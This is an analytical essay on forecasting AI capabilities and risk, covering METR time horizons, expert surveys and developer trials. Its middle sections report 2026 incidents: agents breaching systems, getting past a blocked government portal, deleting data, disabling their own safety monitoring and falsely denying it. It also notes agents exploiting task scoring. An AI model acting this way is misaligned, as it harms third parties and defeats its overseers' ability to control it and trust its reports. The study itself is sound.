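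METR has since published figures from a new test with longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes would grow to about 49 hours in a year. If the working week refers to a 50% success rate, as METR's headline figures usually do, the horizon had reached the top of Cotra's range, about 40 hours, by November.

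The experts on the LEAP panel were further off. When their survey opened on 20 April 2026, the 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, compared with 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was 18 minutes below the experts' median with more than seven months of the year left.

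An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in that time is a doubling about every 216 days. The median expert's forecast therefore matched the long-run trend almost exactly, although growth had been faster for more than a year. Even at the long-run rate, the figure would rise from 3 hours and 6 minutes in May to nearly seven hours by the end of December.

Panellists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. These dates are hard to reconcile with the same groups' forecasts for 2026. A horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 that kept doubling every 216 days would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Either the median expert expected growth to slow sharply, or people answered the two questions without comparing them.

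The latest models may already have an 80% horizon of eight hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which METR put at 16 hours or more. If the ratio is similar for the latest models, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about eight. This rough estimate combines two different sets of tasks and could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but even four hours would be above what all three groups expected for the end of 2026.

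Forecasts like these can also become impossible to score when the test has too few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or longer, so the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the staff to test every release. The accuracy of a forecast of the longest published horizon therefore depends partly on which models METR has time to test.

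### Direction of error, domain knowledge and averaging

Forecasters have underestimated AI performance on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, and their largest misses, on MATH in 2022 and the Olympiad in 2025, were underestimates. But the bias is too inconsistent to correct for. Raising every forecast in the 2025 survey by a third, a correction based on Steinhardt's contest, would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, worsened those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and produced an impossible 117% for SWE-bench Verified. The bias also changes as forecasters learn. After o3, they quickly raised their forecasts, and went slightly too far on FrontierMath.

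The errors are evidence against one version of the practitioner's argument, that public debate has made people expect too much of AI. If it had, forecasters who followed the debate should have regularly overestimated progress. On benchmarks they did so only occasionally, and the enthusiasts who answered the AI Digest survey were close to correct. Those enthusiasts' overestimate of public concern fits the argument better, as does the 2016 respondents' failure to foresee slow progress in robotics.

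Knowing the field seems to help a little. AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four of the tournament's benchmark results, and Steinhardt's forecasts beat the paid generalists' on Hypermind. But by spring 2026 the advantage had gone, since LEAP's superforecasters gave slightly better answers than its experts about the time horizon. None of these studies isolates people with decades of practical experience. The AI Digest's respondents did well although most had five years of experience or less, which suggests that long experience is not necessary for this kind of forecast. However, nobody gave the same questions to a comparable group of veterans.

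Averaging forecasts helps more reliably than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The tournament's median forecasts were much more accurate than those of its typical participant, and this gap was larger than the one between the two groups. Readers can also use a median without deciding whom to trust. But on the revenue question, the median of more than 300 people's forecasts was about half the true figure. Most of them had started from the same outdated number and the same assumption about how fast a company can grow, so their errors did not cancel out.

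The questions above are fairly easy to forecast. Real-world effects are harder, because they often lack the fixed scoring rule and the series of earlier scores that benchmarks have. In her predictions for 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thought it about 80% likely that AI could organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests by the end of the year, and about equally likely that it still could not organise a typical wedding for 100. She named no test for either, and planned to rely on the judgement of friends who know AI well in unclear cases. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. Those predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can tell how bold they were, and therefore whether 33 out of 69 is a good result.

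Epoch AI suspects that the 2025 respondents predicted real-world effects less accurately than benchmark scores partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. It also warns against reading too much into their success on benchmarks. RE-Bench is meant to track the automation of AI research, but its problems are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely involve several tasks at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A forecaster who predicted a RE-Bench score of 1.1 was almost exactly right, but could still have been wrong about how much research an AI could do without help.

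## Expert estimates of risk, and the incidents of 2026

Catastrophe is even harder to forecast than revenue or public concern, but many experts give a "P(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause something like human extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses of 0% (Yann LeCun), about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano) and almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both long warned about AI).

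### Why nobody can score these estimates

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that estimates of P(doom) have no historical record to draw on and no standard method, so each one combines one person's guesses about how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how well governments will respond. People also mean different things by "doom". Forecasters of benchmark scores, by contrast, can start from earlier scores, and they learn the answer within a year or so, which people estimating P(doom) do not.

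Checking the calibration of small probabilities takes many cases. A forecaster who correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events will still see none of them happen about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Human extinction is a single case, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts that had called it unlikely.

The Brier score doesn't help much either. If the true risk this century were 20%, a forecaster who said 0.1% would still have an 80% chance of scoring better than one who said 20%.

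### The 2022 tournament's estimates

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave such probabilities as well as answering its short-term questions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters said 9% and 1%.

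The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.38%.

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with it. Only a few of the short-term questions were about AI, however, so the institute could have missed a real link.

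Other patterns in the answers suggest that temperament or general outlook plays a part. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which have little to do with machine learning, and may share a view of how fragile civilisation is. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates for all the risks, though this is a different skill from forecasting extinction.

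The wording may matter even more here than it did in the surveys of researchers. In a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting under the announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. One reader replied that even a much smaller effect could reduce the experts' estimates from a few per cent to a tiny fraction of one per cent.

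### Eight weeks of structured debate

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out why. It recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

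The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of these small changes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

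The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. They were much closer on the probability of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

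Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds if the answer was not the one they expected. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

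The effect is so small because even a good crux can leave a sceptic far below the concerned group. In the institute's illustration, a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks the crux event has a 20% chance might go up to 3.4% if it happens and down to 0.4% if it does not.

Waiting will not soon settle the disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptics. If the concerned group's 20% probability of catastrophe by 2100 were spread evenly over the years until then, ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.03 times as likely under the sceptics' forecast as under the concerned group's.

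Many of the sceptics found even their own low estimates worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Safety researchers often suspect that their colleagues are unworried because they have never heard the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with 111 people who had published papers on machine learning, studied it at graduate level or worked in it. About one in ten of those invited replied.

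Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that an intelligent system will tend to seek certain things, such as its own survival, because they help with almost any final goal. Only 21% knew this idea fairly well or better, while 63% had at most heard the name. (Field's abstract overstates their unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of it.) For scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard the name. A third had at most heard the name of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue human values.

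People familiar with AI safety research were more worried about the risks. Among those who knew of scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample included eight to ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the study. They knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced much of the correlation. The worry may also have come first, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about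 it.

People can consider an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. And 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

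Field also ran an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or technology, and one was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the news article changed them about as much as the most dramatic warning did. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test. But the sceptics in the structured debate had studied the subject for a median of 80 hours and could explain the other side's case, and their estimate of the risk rose by two hundredths of a percentage point. Unfamiliarity may explain why some engineers haven't thought about the subject, but it can't explain why people who know it well are sceptical.

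### Does selection explain high concern?

Sceptics, in turn, suspect that studies of AI risk attract people who already believe in it. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested. In the structured debate, the concerned participants were recruited through effective altruism contacts and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and also funds work on AI risk.

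This problem matters less than it seems for the debate, because the institute deliberately chose people who disagreed, so its 20% was never an estimate of what experts in general believe. It is more serious for the tournament, where it probably accounts for part of the gap between experts and superforecasters.

Selection cannot account for all expert concern, since even the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as the rest. Selection also works in the other direction, because people who think AI is very dangerous may decline to build it. That would leave those who do build it less worried than the people who understand the technology as a whole.

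Both explanations therefore account for part of the disagreement. Most of it seems to come from how much weight people give to precedent versus theory, and neither side has a record of scored forecasts showing that its approach works better for unprecedented events.

### A risk forecast that could be checked

Sometimes part of a risk estimate can be tested. In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong records when AI would match a team of leading specialists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most expected this to happen around 2030 or later. When researchers then gave the test to existing models, one already matched the specialists.

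So most participants were off by about five years in judging what language models could already do. They were biosecurity specialists, and their training had not prepared them to make that judgement. The forecasters did little better, although the same explanation does not apply to them.

The same experts had also estimated the risk itself. The typical expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at well below 1%, and thought it would be several times higher once AI passed the threshold. They also thought good safeguards could undo most of the increase. Nobody can yet check how accurate these estimates are. But AI had already passed the threshold when the experts gave them, so taken literally, the higher figure already applied. An expert who learns this can conclude that the danger is greater than it seemed, or that the test was easier than it looked and is weaker evidence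 about real laboratories. People who forecast benchmark results face the same choice whenever AI reaches a score earlier than they predicted. Under either interpretation, a government that relied on these experts would have planned its safeguards for the wrong decade.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Until 2026, most evidence about AI systems escaping their limits came from laboratory tests. That summer, companies and governments began to disclose cases that affected outsiders.

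In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then found that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible. It had been testing them on a benchmark of hacking skills and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such work. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it expected such cases to become more common.

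People make too much of the number of actions. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI", and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed them to do. The test called for hacking, and OpenAI had loosened the safeguards. The incident is therefore good evidence of what the models were able to do over several days without help, but weaker evidence of what they do when nobody has asked them to attack anything.

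The Australian case is more informative about that, because the task was harmless. In *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), Anthony Albanese said that an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked it. The model looked for other ways in, reached files that were not public and wrote files to the server. Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer". As of September, investigators had found no sign that it had accessed personal information or reached the wider network, but they were still investigating.

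OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Albanese objected to both the delay and the method, and set up a taskforce to review the case.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a smaller incident in which an Australian asked an AI assistant to get him into a full fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved places months further ahead than the rules allowed. When he asked to move up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

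Developers also reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). That entry is an AI-written summary of news coverage, so it is a weaker source than the official statements.

In September OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework, starting with six. In one of them, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total was 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

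Readers cannot calculate an incident rate from the nineteen cases, because OpenAI has not said how many times its agents ran without trouble, and it may have missed other cases. The company also chooses what to publish. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

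Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, list disclosures by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute from the same weeks as OpenAI's, as well as a press report about a Chinese model that escaped its test environment. They ask whether several developers' models had crossed the same threshold of ability or the timing was a coincidence. The first announcement may also have led other organisations to search their own records.

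### What the incidents show about autonomy

The incidents are evidence against the idea that agents are too unreliable to matter. In the Hugging Face case, agents pursued a goal through thousands of steps without human help.

However, they do not show that agents are reliable. An agent can cause a harmful incident by succeeding once, even if it fails far too often to be useful to an employer. An agent that got past a barrier once in 10,000 attempts would be bad at the job, but a company that ran it a million times would have about a hundred incidents. A practitioner who watches agents fail all day and a security officer who worries about them can therefore both be right about the same system.

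Autonomy also depends on which actions people let an agent take. The gym assistant needed a user's account and a poorly protected booking system, and better protection would have stopped it without changing the model. This supports the practitioners who say that ordinary engineering can prevent much of the harm. But engineers have to apply the precautions everywhere, including on websites whose owners have never heard of the agent.

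### Who had forecast such events

Several groups had described this kind of behaviour in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate had warned in its guidance on AI agents that agents might find loopholes that technically achieve an objective. OpenAI had reportedly warned users that GPT-5.6 might take destructive actions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the July disclosures, includes 24 cases from public documents. METR believes most of these cases happened during real use, and 21 of the 24 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR had also judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating.

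Safety theorists deserve some credit too. Access to blocked information is useful for many goals, so an agent that seeks it to complete a routine research task is behaving roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. But the theory mainly concerns much more capable systems that seek power or resist shutdown, which is very different from stealing a place in a fitness class.

None of these warnings came with a date and a probability. The warning that "agents may find loopholes" was almost certain to come true eventually, so it deserves less credit than a forecast that such an agent would enter a government system by mid-2026. The people who came closest had direct feedback on the question, because they had watched agents misbehave in tests and recorded what they saw.

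The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security specialists just before the main disclosures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected 111 responses from 30 April to 15 July 2026, finishing six days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

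Much of that spread could come from different readings of the phrase "outside human control". The Medicare agent had already met a loose reading of the condition while the survey was open, but nothing in 2026 came close to meeting a strict one, in which people lose control and can't get it back. Respondents gave lower estimates when the question was more definite. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

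When asked whether operators could detect an agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% of respondents said it depended entirely on how the system was set up, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. OpenAI was slow to find or disclose some of its own cases, which gives the pessimists some support.

The sample limits what these figures can prove. The institute recruited through professional networks, and 85% of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But the survey closed before the July headlines, so they can't have caused the concern. Asking the same people again would show how much real incidents change expert opinion.

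### What "over-persistence" leaves open

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two further cases, which OpenAI described on 20 October. During their tasks, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring, and one of them then denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing its goal when it should stop, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

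Over-persistence plausibly explains the Medicare and gym cases. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent that gives up at the first obstacle earns little reward. An agent trained this way may not have learned to distinguish obstacles that are faults to work around from obstacles someone put there to keep it out.

The false denial is harder to explain this way, because by then the agent had no barrier left to get past. It may simply have made a mistake, as language models often do. Or it may have learned in training that admitting to a violation lowers its reward. A mistake would call for better record-keeping, but if the agent learned to conceal violations, companies cannot rely on what their agents report.

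It is also unclear whether the agents misunderstood their permissions or recognised the limits and ignored them. Clearer instructions would fix the problem only if the agents had misunderstood. Researchers could test this by telling agents plainly that they must not cross a barrier, then measuring how often they do. Good results would be weaker evidence, though, if the models can tell that they are being tested. Reading the agents' written reasoning may not settle the question either. Fortune reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

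"Benign" describes only the motive. Whether a persistent agent gets into a system depends on its skill. Even if over-persistence is the whole explanation and the models have no hidden aims, the same habit will do more damage as autonomy grows, unless developers train it away or other people's defences improve as quickly.

### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote of "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

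On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

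The Medicare breach shows how valuable insiders' access can be. It happened in June, but the Australian public only learned of it in late September. Until then, anyone at OpenAI who knew about it had better evidence about agents than any independent expert. Insiders' reports that particular models are hard to control therefore deserve considerable weight, especially when employees of competing companies say similar things.

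Employees of AI companies have conflicting incentives when they talk about risk. Many hold shares and could lose money in a slowdown, which makes them more believable when they call for one. But a warning that a company's models are too powerful to release also advertises how powerful they are, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more than the companies that helped to write them. Some employees may also want to be on record as having objected if something goes wrong. It is therefore unclear whether to adjust their risk estimates up or down to account for self-interest.

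A bigger problem is that these sources don't establish how many employees hold this view or how large they think the risk is. The letter does not show what share of the signatories' colleagues read it and declined to sign. "A real risk" is as vague as Selsam's "real possibility", and "many" in the Axios report could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. Employees who talk to one another every day may also share the same error, so a thousand signatures are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements.

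Access to the models also helps experts less when a question depends on more than the models themselves. An engineer who has watched an unreleased agent evade its monitors knows something important about that agent, but whether such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe also depends on how the agent's successors develop, what people allow them to access and how quickly governments and other companies react. The companies could make their staff's warnings easier to judge by publishing, for each new model, how often agents exceed their permissions per thousand tasks, and by letting outside evaluators check the count.

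## Tests of how autonomous AI systems are, and what experienced users believed

Researchers have used timed tasks, freelance projects and internal company records to measure how much useful work AI agents do on their own. Counting how often agents exceed their permissions would not show this. In one study, researchers also asked experienced users how much AI was helping them, which makes it possible to check the users' judgement.

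### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers from large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, which averaged two hours each.

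The developers forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. They had listed the jobs beforehand, so they could not pick ones that suited AI after seeing the toss. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Becker and colleagues also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the study's result, and offered up to $50 for accurate predictions.

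| Estimate | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could have been tiny. The evidence that people misjudged the effect is stronger, because all four estimates lie far outside that interval.

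The trial had only 16 developers, who reported their own working times, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. They also knew their code very well and worked to high standards, so AI probably had less to contribute than it would have in an unfamiliar project. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warn that the result does not show that AI is useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to help in the same projects.

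The result only partly supports the practitioner's argument. AI was less useful than nearly everyone expected, as sceptical practitioners say. But the developers were practitioners too, at least in software, and after many hours of using the tools they still believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They had done each job only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

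### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and many now used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results the following February. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

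Neither result rules out that AI had no effect, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

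A trial can miss a large gain from AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If someone had one such task and eight two-hour tasks on which AI made no difference, all nine would take 36 hours without AI and 18 with it. If the developer submitted only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial would show no gain.

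The refusals show what developers believed about AI, and the first trial had shown such beliefs can be wrong. People may also refuse to give up a tool because they enjoy it. One of the original developers who was invited back was torn between helping the research and continuing to use AI. Still, someone who reports a drop from 20 hours to two is unlikely to be mistaken about whether AI helped, even if the true speedup is smaller.

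METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup. So an engineer has little to support a claim that agents triple their speed, or that agents don't speed them up at all. They could learn more by tossing a coin before each job to decide whether to use agents, and recording the hours each job takes, for a few months.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Both trials measured how much AI helps a person, not how autonomous it is. To measure time horizons, METR has agents work alone on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and compares their success with how long the tasks take people.

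METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times in total. It averages the successful times using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

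Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. More capable agents have a higher *α*, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*).

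GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post about METR's results. The longer time is about two and a half doublings of the shorter one, which makes *β* about 0.57. If the same curve held up to 99%, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The half-minute is therefore only an illustration, but it helps explain why engineers who need near-certainty may find an agent far less capable than they would expect from its 50% horizon.

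*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. On the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November, the best models could finish about a week's work.

These figures are hard to combine into one series because the tasks changed. METR (2026) reported that an earlier change, in January 2026, left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days but cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

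### Criticisms of the measure

The human times are less certain than the method assumes. For 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set, too few people succeeded or their times were unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

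The people METR times are also unfamiliar with the project. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, and says its times are probably too long for someone who does equivalent work every day. When an engineer watches an agent complete a "two-hour task" in familiar code, the same task may take the engineer much less than two hours.

Some of the recorded successes are not what an employer would want. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring, according to Metavert. Solutions that don't exploit the scoring can also be unusable. METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a research note whose title states that maintainers would not accept many code changes that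 pass SWE-bench's tests.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) included self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs in its comparison. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different levels, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. For some work, the time a task takes humans may be the wrong scale altogether. Fithian cites research in which human time predicted AI success poorly on questions about videos and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On METR's software tasks, it predicts success well except for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. That exception mostly affects the figures for older models, but nobody knows whether there is another among much longer tasks.

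The idea of task length becomes less clear for tasks of a week or more. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are separate problems. Cotra points out that many long software projects are partly like this. A team can divide a month's project among its members, even though it couldn't usefully divide an hour of debugging. If agents could divide projects this way, an agent that reliably managed two weeks' work might be enough for projects of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers who know nothing about the rest of it might take two months.

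The November tasks address some of these complaints because they include open-ended work and work that depends on judgement. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised that models did worse on such tasks, according to Newsroom America. The results support a narrower form of the practitioner's view. Agents can now work alone for long stretches on software with a clear test of success, but this is much weaker evidence of what they can do on work without such a test.

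### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun gave the best-known theoretical reason for expecting agents to fail at long tasks. Since 2023 he has argued in talks that if a language model has some chance of going wrong at each step, its chance of staying on course falls exponentially with the number of steps. He was speaking of the words a model produces one after another, but practitioners make the same argument about an agent's actions. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, and all *n* steps must succeed, then:

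Chance of finishing = *s*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes 100 steps 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. This matches many engineers' experience of agents that do each small step well but still get the whole job wrong.

Under the same formula, a system with a tenth of the error rate per step can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. So even if LeCun is right about how errors accumulate, small improvements in accuracy per step could produce large gains in autonomy.

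The calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. In practice an agent, like a person, can notice that a program has crashed, read the error message and try again. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its mistakes, leaving lasting errors on 0.1% of steps. Its chance of finishing 100 steps is then 90% rather than 37%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's researchers attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

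The calculation also assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step and on every task. If it were the same for each minute of human work, an agent with a 50% chance of success on a task of 2 hours and 17 minutes would have a 25% chance on one twice as long, and its chance would halve again with each further increase of that length. The table compares this with the curve implied by GPT-5's two published horizons.

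| Human time for the task | Success with a constant error rate | Success on GPT-5's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
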